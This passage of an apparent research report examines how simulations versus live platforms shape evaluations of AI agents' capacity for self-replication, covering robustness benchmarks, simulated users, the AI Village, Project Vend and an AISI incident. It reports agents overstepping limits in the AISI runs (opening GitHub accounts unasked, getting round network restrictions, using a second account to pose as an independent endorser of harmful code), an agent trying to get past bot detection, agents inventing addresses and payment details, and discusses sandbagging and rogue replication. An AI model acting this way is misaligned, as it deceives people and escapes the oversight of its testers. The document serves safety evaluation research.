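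## Experiments that add errors and resistance to simulations

Comparing an emulator with the live service shows where the two differ, but not how much the differences change an agent's score. Researchers can measure this effect by adding errors and resistance to a simulation and rerunning the same tasks.

### One error on the first call

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the model reads a request, such as a question about the capital of Brazil, and a list of tools. It has to call the right tool with the right values. The researchers tried 22 kinds of change and recorded how far accuracy fell. They linked each kind to a fault that developers had reported in agent software or to published research.

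Accuracy on the unchanged tasks averaged about 66%. The effect of the changes, in percentage points, depended on the type:

- Noisy text, such as typing errors in the request or reworded tool descriptions, cost less than 5 points.
- Extra tools, including ones with the same name as the correct tool, mostly cost 10 to 20 points.
- Runtime errors, in which a tool fails after the model has called it, cost about 30 points.
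- Misleading information about the tools, such as their names, prices and speed, cost about 40 points.

The small figure for noisy text is an average over four kinds of change. Typing errors alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points. A change of language can have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues' paper on the sim-to-real gap reports earlier results in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language where the tool expected English. A mock that accepts any text in a field would hide this problem.

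Part of the 40-point drop for misleading information may come from the way the researchers built the test. For OpenAI's o4-mini, four of the six changes in this group lowered the score by only 10 to 16 points. The other two, which abbreviated the correct tool's name, lowered it by about 60 points each. In a worked example of one of these two, the user asks for neither low cost nor speed, and a wrong tool still has the full, familiar name, so choosing that tool is an understandable mistake.

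Runtime errors are closer to the errors an agent would get from a cloud provider. This table gives accuracy for each type of error, with averages across all 21 models calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Error on the first call | Average of 21 models | o4-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Malformed reply | 52% | 67% | 60% |
| Timeout | 51% | 62% | 73% |
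| Server error (HTTP 500) | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| Reply in an unexpected format | 36% | 52% | 41% |
| Rate limit (HTTP 429) | 23% | 7% | 49% |
| Invalid credentials (HTTP 401) | 17% | 10% | 13% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the variation between error types as small compared with the variation between models. Their detailed results don't really support this, because o4-mini lost 4 points after a malformed reply but 64 after a rate-limit error.

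The paper's overview describes the unexpected-format error as a parameter that is no longer valid, which would be a form of interface drift. But the message models received was about the format of the tool's reply, so we can infer little from the result about how an agent would cope if a provider renamed a field in its sign-up form.

### What the scoring rewards

The test software adds a runtime error in four steps:

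1. The model makes its first call to a tool.
2. The software intercepts the call and returns a fixed error message instead of the result.
3. The model gets one more turn.
4. If it now calls the right tool with the right values, it earns full credit. If it gives up or makes a wrong call, it earns nothing.

This is a sensible way to score a timeout, because trying again is usually the right response. It works less well for the two errors with the largest drops. The rate-limit message indicates that the model has exceeded a per-minute limit, so an immediate retry might well fail on a live service. The credentials message indicates that the login details are invalid or have expired, and resending them would not fix that. A model that stops and asks the user for new credentials gets no credit, although many users would want it to do that.

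The drops for these two errors therefore probably reflect caution as well as inability. The researchers' analysis of one small model fits this explanation. In 47% of its 808 failures across all six errors, the model wrote a message instead of calling a tool, often advising the user to try again later. In the other 53%, it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different values.

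The scoring gives full credit for a retry that a real provider might refuse, and none for stopping when that is reasonable. So a low score after a credentials error doesn't necessarily mean that an agent would handle a real one badly.

An account held for suspected fraud differs from a random request failure, which an agent can often overcome by retrying. If each request fails independently with probability *q*, for reasons unrelated to the customer, an agent that tries up to *n* times fails completely with probability *q*^*n*. If 30% of requests fail, three tries reduce the chance of complete failure to 2.7%.

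Now suppose the requests work, but the provider puts 30% of new accounts on hold. Those accounts are still on hold after three tries, because the provider judges the same customer and history each time. Further tries may prolong the hold, since a provider can count repeated attempts as a sign of fraud. Making random errors more frequent in a simulation doesn't reproduce this, because an agent can still get past them by retrying.

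A tester could simulate an account hold more directly by keeping the account blocked however often the agent retries, and by sending an email from the simulated provider asking for information. The test could record whether the agent notices the email, answers it, waits or keeps repeating its request. This would measure how agents respond to a hold, but not how often real providers would release the account.

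Zhou and colleagues also list eight kinds of failure that they have left for future versions. In one, a tool reports success without changing anything, and agents sometimes respond by repeating the same action endlessly. In another, a tool returns out-of-date information, much as a cloud provider may briefly omit a new server from its list. Both would be useful in a replication test. For example, an agent that acts on a false report of success may try to use a server that doesn't exist.

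### Model size, training and persistence

Larger models were more accurate on the unchanged tasks, but they didn't reliably recover better from errors. Runtime errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 29 points at 8 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion and 38 at 32 billion. In another family, MUA-RL, the drop was between 20 and 23 points at all three sizes.

The training method made a clearer difference. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate examples lost 58 points and almost never recovered from an error. A model of the same size trained through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, lost 32 points.

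Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with reinforcement learning on tasks altered to include typing errors, extra tools and misleading names, but no runtime errors. The model lost 23 points. It gave up less often after an error, so they think the training made it more persistent. However, a larger share of its remaining failures were wrong calls.

Persistence helps an agent on this benchmark but could count against it during an account review. An improved score on a test with random errors therefore doesn't imply that the agent would do better with a real provider's fraud department.

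The study also tested models far less capable than the best models of 2026, which matter most for replication and may recover from a timeout almost every time. The only closed model was o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, and the others had at most 32 billion parameters. AgentRobustBench is therefore better evidence that the type of error matters than of how many points a current frontier model would lose. Its tasks are also very short, and an agent with more turns could recover later or make its situation worse.

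*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) uses a scoring method that suits refusals better. One score measures whether the agent makes the correct calls. When a feature is limited or the system fails, another score compares the agent's response with a reference response for that error. An agent that rightly stops and explains the problem can therefore earn credit.

The WildAGTEval benchmark tests each difficulty alone, after a conversation in which all the earlier calls were correct, and also tests difficulties as they accumulate. Opening a cloud account is more like the cumulative test, because a wrong address at the start may cause the card check to fail several steps later.

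### Services that a language model imitates

Writing an emulator takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a language model play the service instead. During the test, the model receives each request from the agent and writes the reply that the service would supposedly have sent. This differs from the Lark and AWS simulators described earlier, which a language model wrote but which then ran as ordinary software.

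Simulating a service with a language model is cheap and flexible, and it can produce plausible refusals that no programmer thought of. Its weakness is keeping track of what each customer has done, because the model may write a convincing reply without determining what should have changed in the service's records.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 400 test cases from 167 simulated services, covering subjects from mutual funds to one-time login codes. In each case, the model received the service's current records, a request and the program code for handling it, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the records. The researchers ran the code to find the correct answer, then scored the reply and the updated records separately.

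The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without letting them reason at length before answering. The models got the records right in 99–100% of cases when a request should have left them unchanged, but in only 10–23% of cases when it should have changed something.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of changes rose, from 36–72% across the models with one change to no more than 4% for any model with five. Some requests make the same simple change to many records at once, and models handled those better, so the decline wasn't perfectly steady. In many of the harder cases, models reported no changes.

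When GPT-5.4 simulated the service, it wrote exactly the right reply to 76% of requests that changed the records, but got the records right for only 23%. An agent would therefore often see a normal confirmation when the service had recorded the wrong thing or nothing.

These percentages somewhat understate how well the models would do in practice. The records had to match completely, so one wrong field counted as a failure. Some fields, such as the exact time of a transaction, are impossible to predict without running the code, but a wrong timestamp would rarely matter to an agent signing up for a server.

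The test was easier than real use in other ways. The models received the correct records before every request, so they never had to remember a long conversation, and their earlier mistakes did not affect later requests. They also had the service's code, which a model imitating AWS's sign-up checks would not have.

When a customer opens an account, the provider may record their details, the result of a phone check, a payment method, an activation status and a set of quotas. A language model playing the provider could easily confirm the new account and then lose some of this information. Losing the record of a failed phone check would make the simulation more lenient than the real service, while losing a successful one and requiring it again would make it stricter. The direction of the error could differ between runs, which would make scores hard to interpret.

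Specialised training helped only a little. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to simulate services, and its records were right in 45% of the 400 cases, compared with 42% for the best frontier model. It did better in cases with one to four changes, but like the other models it nearly always failed in those with five or more.

A tester can avoid much of the problem by storing the accounts, quotas and failed checks in ordinary software and using a language model only to write the parts that need natural language, such as an email from customer support. The model could still contradict the records, but it couldn't change them.

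### Simulated customers, support staff and reviewers

Language models also play people in agent tests, and this can change the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a large study using τ-bench. In this benchmark, an AI agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same roles.

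The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the tasks easier, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with the most helpful ones. With four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour, its success rate was lower than with humans. The researchers think this was because these four followed the instructions for their roles badly, not because they were more realistic.

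The conversations suggest why most simulated customers were easier to serve. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at once, while people often started with a vague request and left the agent to ask for details. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, whereas simulated customers often tried another approach.

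More capable models weren't consistently better at imitating people. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall similarity score from 71 to 65 out of 100.

A 14-point gap in success rates can widen over several conversations. An agent that had to succeed in three independent conversations would have about a 47% chance at the higher rate of 77.8% (0.778^3) and a 26% chance at the human rate of 63.6% (0.636^3).

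In tests of replication, an agent might have to persuade a stranger to pay for something, explain a failed phone check to support staff, or convince a reviewer that it needs a larger GPU quota. AISI hasn't specified who plays the people in RepliBench's persuasion tasks. If language models play any of these roles, the τ-bench results are a reason to suspect they are too cooperative.

The study doesn't establish this, because its simulated people were customers. A customer wants the agent to succeed and has a reason to answer its questions. A reviewer deciding about a suspicious account has different instructions, can see records the applicant can't, and may be blamed for approving a fraudster. A language model told to act as a strict reviewer might approve too many applications or reject nearly everyone.

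When GPT-5.1 rated the study's completed conversations, it was more generous than people about how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A model that tends to be agreeable in conversation therefore isn't necessarily agreeable in every decision it makes.

Some companies already use language models in customer support. A language model could imitate these companies' support more faithfully than a human actor if it had similar instructions and the same power to approve requests. A tester would need to know how each company divides the work between software and staff.

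Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated people for broad comparisons and then having real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The same method could test simulated reviewers. Experienced fraud reviewers and a language model could judge the same invented applications, some honest and some fraudulent, with the same information. The tester would then know how often the model was more lenient or stricter than the reviewers.

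## What happened when agents used live platforms

On a live platform the refusals, errors and customers are real, but testers have to prevent harm, usually by blocking the last step of a task or having a person supply the accounts. Both precautions matter for replication because they can keep the agent from opening accounts and paying, which is when providers examine strangers most closely.

### 153 tasks on real websites

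*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. The tasks included ordering food, booking appointments, applying for jobs and requesting insurance quotes.

To keep the agents from placing real orders, the researchers intercepted one request per task:

1. A person completes the task in a browser that records everything, and identifies the request that would commit the order or application.
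2. The agent attempts the same task on the live site.
3. If the agent sends the final request, software in the browser copies it and stops it before it reaches the site's server. Everything the agent sent earlier has gone through normally.

In the 153 human runs, the software caught every final request and blocked no ordinary browsing by mistake.

An agent in this test therefore faces the real login page, bot detection and rules about what a form will accept. The test doesn't show whether the shop would have taken the payment, because the card's bank receives no authorisation request. The test also omits any review that follows an order. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with compulsory phone codes or government-ID checks, paid subscriptions, and payments they couldn't safely intercept. That makes sense for a test of everyday assistants, but the first of these exclusions would have ruled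 out the older AWS sign-up.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 came second with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. The human reference runs took a median of about four and a half minutes.

A language model judged each run by comparing it with the human run. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

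An agent could pass without trying to place the order. The eight models' scores add up to about 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the interception, so the software caught no final request in at least 104 of the passing runs. In most of these, something may have blocked the agent at a permitted stopping point after it had done all the earlier steps, which the scoring rules count as a pass. The software may also have missed requests from agents that took an unusual route.

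### Bot detection and other causes of failure

Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and labelled the causes. Some runs had more than one.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot detection | 8 |
| Agent stopped before the final step | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong product | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details | 2 |

Sonnet failed 102 tasks. If bot detection affected 8 in every 26 of them, it accounted for about 31 failures. If Sonnet completed all 31 on copies of the sites with no bot detection, its score would rise from 33% to about 54%. It probably wouldn't, since an agent can get into a site and still order the wrong thing. The estimate is also rough because the sample is small. Even if the researchers had drawn it at random, the true share of failures affected by bot detection could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

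Bot detection stopped agents at Zillow, Indeed and Instacart, among others. At PayPal, the only payment company among the paper's examples, Sonnet recognised the CAPTCHA but didn't complete the task. On Zillow, GLM-5 recognised the bot detection, tried and failed to get past it, and eventually went to a different rental site, where it submitted nothing.

People had completed the same tasks with the same recording software, so some of the checks may respond to how a visitor behaves. The researchers point to differences in typing and pointer movement, but they didn't test this explanation separately. A site can also change, or treat a connection differently, between two visits.

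GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is low mostly for reasons unrelated to the websites, so it is a poor measure of how well live sites resist the agent. In at least half of its runs, its browser sent no requests, so no site could have blocked it. Agents also refused some harmless tasks because of their safety training.

Some errors would have looked like successes in a simple mock. In a DoorDash task, Sonnet said both items in the cart were correct, but the request its browser sent at checkout lacked the cart's identifier. On another shopping site, the browser sent an order form with an empty address while the agent was still filling it in. A mock that counts any request to the checkout address as a purchase would pass both runs. In a third task, the judging model passed a run in which Sonnet had made up a phone number for a charity's form. Because the software blocks final requests, nobody knows whether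 the charity would have checked the number.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the same models' much higher scores on older benchmarks such as WebArena, which uses copies of websites. The difference is real but hard to interpret, because the tasks are different and developers have had longer to improve their models on the older benchmarks. The comparison in *WebChoreArena* has the same weakness.

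*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes a project that uses agents as substitute shoppers to find usability problems. Several sites, including the clothing retailer Shein, blocked its agents because of their network connections and inconsistent browser details. The paper concludes that reliable access would require the site's permission. According to the paper, testing what shoppers do after logging in would also require a test account from the site, and bot detection may be stricter at that stage.

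### Keeping the visitor the same and changing the shop

*Get In, Decide, Prove* sends the same simple visitor to many shops to separate a site's refusals from an agent's mistakes. The visitor has no difficult task, so a failure to read a page mostly reflects the site.

On 30 September 2026, the researchers used two programs to visit the home pages of 555 businesses that two payment processors name as clients. One was a basic page fetcher, and the other was an automated browser. Both identified themselves as software, and neither tried to get past a barrier.

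Each of the two visitors could read about three quarters of the home pages. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither could read the page. Of these sites, 76 answered both visitors with a challenge, a block or an error code. The rest had other problems, such as not responding. The failure rate varied by sector, from 8% for sports and venues to 29% for retail and 43% for travel, although the travel group had only 35 sites.

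Twenty-five sites served their home page to the basic program but challenged or refused the automated browser, and ten did the opposite. A simulation with only one on/off setting for blocking software can't represent either group.

A waiting-room page and a CAPTCHA page both blocked access but returned the status code for success, and the researchers' software first counted them as readable. An agent that relies on status codes could make the same mistake, so a mock service that returns a clear error code with every refusal is a bit too easy.

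The 18.9% can't be read as the rate at which shops reject AI agents, because the researchers sent no undisclosed visitor for comparison and some sites may have refused anyone connecting from that network. In a closer study of four large merchants, three refused the declared visitors at the pages where they sell things. An AI assistant using an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step, could read those pages at all three. But that browser also differed from the declared visitors in other ways, so the declaration may not be what caused the refusals.

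A third kind of failure comes from information missing from the page. The researchers assessed 330 online shops by fixed rules and could determine the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18 of them. Without the full price, an agent with a strict budget may be unable to decide whether to buy, even if it can access the site and reads every page correctly. The true number is probably higher than 18, because the rules counted the total as unknown whenever a page mentioned tax without giving a rate, and an AI model that audited a sample of judgments about prices and terms agreed with only 62% of them. Still, many real shops don't give a complete price, as simulated shops usually do.

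Access also changed over time. At 13 of the 330 shops, the result for the offer page was different the next day.

The visitors never opened a cart, a login page or a checkout, so their results cover an earlier stage than *ClawBench* does. Neither study covers the seller's decision to accept or reject a payment.

### Nine months of the AI Village

Long-running deployments go further because agents can register, post, sell things and face the consequences. The best-documented one is the AI Village. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months, April to December 2025, when 19 models worked on 16 goals such as raising money for charity and gaining readers for a newsletter.

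Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the other agents. The organisers supplied the Google accounts, so the agents didn't have to pass Google's sign-up checks. This gave them a significant advantage, because AWS's newer sign-up process accepts a Google login.

The agents registered some real accounts and raised some real money. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving and created a Twitter account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a JustGiving page at the same time but failed. Over the campaign, the agents raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another. The donations were for the charities, so the campaign didn't test whether the agents could receive and keep money themselves.

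During that first goal, people could talk to the agents in the chat. The organisers closed the chat to people partway through a later competition in which the agents ran online shops and made about $200. After that, agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, and one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. Tekofsky calls these later results almost fully autonomous but notes that the agents' customers and readers were often people who already followed the project. Strangers would probably have bought less.

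According to AI Digest's log of the project, five agents each put a personal website online through the hosting company Netlify in October 2025. In 2023, one of Kinniment and colleagues' agents failed to register with two web hosting companies. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the log doesn't show how the agents got their Netlify accounts, and a personal website needs far less computing power than a large model.

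Platforms did stop some of the agents:

- Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. The agent had been commenting to build up enough standing to post in larger forums.
- Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro after the agent had accidentally posted its password. The log doesn't give Twitter's reason.
- CAPTCHAs and platform errors held up recruitment for the experiment, which got 39 of the 126 responses it needed.

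A language model wrote the log's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors, so the second and third cases are less certain than the first.

Reddit refused the agent after it had signed up and started using its account. A simulation that ends when the site creates the account would have scored o1's registration as a success. A better simulation would keep running and let the site withdraw the account based on how the agent used it.

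Another obstacle depended on the model. The Claude agents declined to tick boxes that read "I am not a robot". Ticking such a box often triggers other checks, but the wording alone stopped these agents. Their refusal is some evidence of how those models behaved in spring 2025, but very little evidence of how well the checks work.

The agents may have lost more time to their own mistakes than to problems with the platforms. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not list a product in its shop for most of two weeks because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and it concluded that the system was broken. According to the AI Digest log, 48% of the bugs the agents reported during one week could not be reproduced. An evaluator who relied on the agents' reports would have blamed many of these failures on the websites.

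Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims, to charities and others. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up the rest of the addresses. A simulated mail service that accepts any address with an @ sign would have recorded about 300 successful messages, which could have hidden the mistake.

Tekofsky describes the events as existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. Each model ran as a single copy with one continuous memory, so an early misunderstanding could affect weeks of work. The agents also distracted each other. The models improved a lot during the year, and those that joined late in 2025 kept going after setbacks that had made earlier ones give up. Models released in 2026 may have much less trouble with the same interfaces, but their improved ability wouldn't make Reddit more willing to host them.

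### A simulated vending business and a real one

The AI Village had no simulated version to compare it with, but one vending machine business does. *Vending-Bench* (2025) simulates such a business, with an agent running it. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy, but doing this sensibly for a long time is hard, and performance often got worse as a run went on. The paper notes that running such a business involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also be dangerous.

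*Vending-Bench and Project Vend*, a secondary summary on systems-analysis.ru, reports that some models made more money on average than a human did in the simulation, but that results varied widely and some runs collapsed after the agent misunderstood its situation.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, then let an agent run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which they named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money.

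Claudius had little trouble with suppliers at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it found sellers of unusual products through web search, including two that sold a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. Retailers delivered the goods and Andon Labs handled the stock, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* reports that in later deployments the company could help with ordering for a fee. Suppliers may therefore have been dealing with a company rather than an unknown program, so the shop is poor evidence of whether a supplier would accept an agent acting alone.

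Claudius told customers to send money to a Venmo account it had made up, although the shop had a real one (VendingMarketWatch, *Can AI run a successful vending business?*). A simulation that adds money to the agent's balance after every sale can't produce this error, because the agent never has to tell anyone where to pay.

Customers did the most damage to the shop. They talked Claudius, the agent running it, into discounts, and it sold products at a loss. It also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. A simulated customer who only decides whether to buy at the listed price can't haggle. But many of the real customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so the shop may have been harder to run than an ordinary one.

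PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who argues that simulated safety tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. His company runs real-world deployments, so it has an interest in the claim. The case partly supports him, but the simulated agents also had failures, and nobody ran the same model in both settings under matching conditions.

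For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius more tools, including one for creating payment links so that it could collect money before ordering. The shop became profitable, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Anthropic changed the models and tools at the same time, so the better result can't be credited to the models alone.

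Andon Labs also changed its simulation based on what it had learned from real deployments. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version that runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. The builders put an agent in a real setting, record what goes wrong, and add those problems to the simulation. This is a practical way to find where a simulation is too lenient without access to anyone's private rules. It works less well for account approval, because a provider may refuse a new account once and give no reason, whereas a real shop has customers every day.

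### Unplanned contact in July 2026

In July 2026, agents being tested at AISI opened accounts on a live platform without being asked. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the details.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in which an agent had to find protected information. It gave the agents access to the real internet, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

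Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project on GitHub, where developers share and review code. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical paper, reports that the agent created one GitHub account to propose the change and another to pose as an independent person endorsing it.

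AISI's report makes it possible to separate the controls that stopped the agent from those that didn't:

- GitHub's sign-up process let the agent open more than one account.
- GitHub also had some network restrictions, which the agent got around. The traffic this produced set off an alarm at AISI.
- The maintainer of the software project refused the code.
- A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which limited its effect.
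- AISI's staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July, about three days.

GitHub later confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms and helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but writes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

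This is one of the clearest public examples of an agent passing a live platform's sign-up process on its own initiative. GitHub accounts are a relatively easy case, though, because they are free and a platform loses little by giving one to a stranger. A cloud company that rents out GPU servers could lose much more.

The agents also left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and reused. This can't happen in a test that gives every attempt a fresh copy of the environment. On a live platform, one successful registration may be enough for several agents, so leftovers from earlier attempts can help later ones as well as hurt them.

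Willison found the outcome unsurprising, given that AISI had allowed open internet access and turned off the filters. AISI agrees that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. It also found that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its proper limits. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had all they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

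Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and that models in the disclosed cases sometimes compromised outside systems. Most of these cases involved attacks on computers rather than attempts to become a customer, so they are weaker evidence of how sign-up and payment checks perform.

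### How far the counts can be trusted

The 10 runs out of 122, about 8%, came from the July batch, which AISI examined because an alarm had gone off. Staff and software reviewed every run in that batch, so the count isn't limited to what triggered the alarm. Batches without an alarm are likely to have lower rates. AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations, which would give a better estimate.

The rest of the public record has the same problem. Incident reports rarely cover agents that a sign-up page blocks within seconds, which makes platforms look weaker than they are. They also omit agents that open an account without attracting attention, so platforms can look stronger than they are. Nobody outside the platforms can tell which group is larger.

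The studies with known numbers of attempts avoid this but stop earlier. The table lists how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Evidence | Opening an account | Paying or being paid | Action against an account later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawBench* | Live for some tasks, with none that require a phone code or identity document | Final request blocked | Not studied |
| *Get In, Decide, Prove* | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not studied |
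| AI Village | Live for some services; Google accounts supplied | Real donations and sales | Suspensions by Reddit and Twitter |
| Project Vend | Payment account already in place | Real sales to office customers | Unknown |
| AISI's July runs | Live at GitHub | Unknown | GitHub removed material after AISI contacted it |

None of these rows records a bank or a GPU rental company deciding whether to accept an unsupervised agent as a new customer. The closest cases are the CAPTCHA at PayPal, which came before any such decision, and the free or low-cost accounts at GitHub, Twitter and JustGiving.

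The platforms could fill some of this gap from their own records. GitHub, for example, could report whether, before AISI got in touch, its systems had flagged the accounts that AISI's agents opened, and how many other attempts from the same runs had failed. Two accounts are too few to generalize from, but the answer would show whether the sign-up checks missed the agents or detected something and let them continue.

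## What a pass or a failure in simulation implies

Conclusions about replication rest mostly on simulations because there are no records of real banks and GPU rental companies assessing unsupervised agents. AISI's main conclusion is an inability argument based on agents' failures. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers at the time relied mainly on inability to argue that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe.

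### What a failure has to show

If renting a server is necessary for replication, an agent that can't rent one can't replicate. Passing that test doesn't show that an agent can replicate, because it may still fail at another step, perhaps one nobody thought to test.

A failure matters more at some points in the fault tree than at others. Analysts join conditions with an "and" gate when all must hold, and with an "or" gate when any one is enough. AISI considers all four main abilities necessary, so a model that completely lacks one can't replicate. Within the resources branch, however, an agent can obtain either money or computing power. A model that fails the identity check can't get money through a bank but could still use cryptocurrency, which the models handled well in 2025. AISI interpreted the failed identity checks as evidence about access to banks. They are good evidence of that, but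 much weaker evidence about replication.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, lists what a full inability argument needs. A red team (people who look for ways a system could cause harm) first identifies the strategies a system might use, then designs substitute tasks that the system would have to manage to carry them out. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training to bring out the ability, and must remain incapable for as long as it is in use. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users.

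RepliBench's identity-verification result doesn't fully meet this standard. AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests. It also expected better image generators to change the result soon, so the failure in April 2025 was evidence about the models and tools available then.

The simulated service must also be no harder than the easiest real route. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyberattacks, advises developers to test at least the "easiest" ways of causing harm, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. For bank accounts, this means imitating the least demanding firm an agent could use, rather than a typical one. RepliBench's simple KYC system is probably easier to pass than most banks' checks, but it could still be harder than opening an account at a firm that asks for no documents.

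Faults in a test can make it unintentionally hard. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes tasks that take a skilled person that long half the time. METR then read many of the failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because reading only failed runs can reveal tasks that are unfairly hard but not ones that are unfairly easy.

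### Whether the agent did its best

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines inability as being unable to do something even with enough motivation and nothing else in the way. A test can show inability only if the agent performs as well as it can. The agent may underperform because the tester gave it poor tools or instructions, or because the model does so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

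In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* treated sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) as hypothetical and current models as very unlikely to be capable of it. AISI has since confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to. It also used software to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models underperforming without being told to. It found no models that wrote about an intention to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

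That search could only find intentions the models wrote down. AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on a more complex task involving tools, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from real mistakes. Replication tasks are also complex and involve tools, so this weakness applies to them.

METR also asked OpenAI for assurances, for example that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but didn't independently verify them. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, but calls its evidence weak.

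### The case that simulated success overstates ability

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, keeps them and evades shutdown. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in real settings. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

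METR expects replication to be even harder. An agent trying to avoid fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement would need to carry out more complex operations much more reliably. METR concluded that agents from OpenAI were very unlikely to manage this over the following six months if progress stayed on trend. That period has ended, so the forecast doesn't cover today's models.

The argument behind the forecast is still useful, but METR's upper bound is a judgement drawn from other kinds of work. METR measured mostly software tasks and compared them with its experience of agents doing ordinary work. It didn't measure how often a fraud department refuses an agent.

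Reliability is hard to achieve even when no one is working against the agent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 30 minutes.

The calculations from here on use invented probabilities to show how the arguments work. They don't estimate any real agent's chances.

If replication takes 20 independent steps, an agent with a 99% chance of completing each step will complete all of them 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 50%, about one time in a million.

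Pass@10 makes low reliability hard to see, since an agent that succeeds on about 6.7% of independent attempts still scores 50%. If four stages each have this success rate and the agent gets ten fresh attempts at every stage, it completes all four about 6% of the time. With one attempt at each stage, its chance is about 1 in 50,000, so the result depends heavily on whether the provider allows retries.

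A mock that resets between attempts always does. A live service may block the applicant after a failure. Let *p* be the chance of success on one attempt and *b* the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent block. The chance of success within *n* attempts is then

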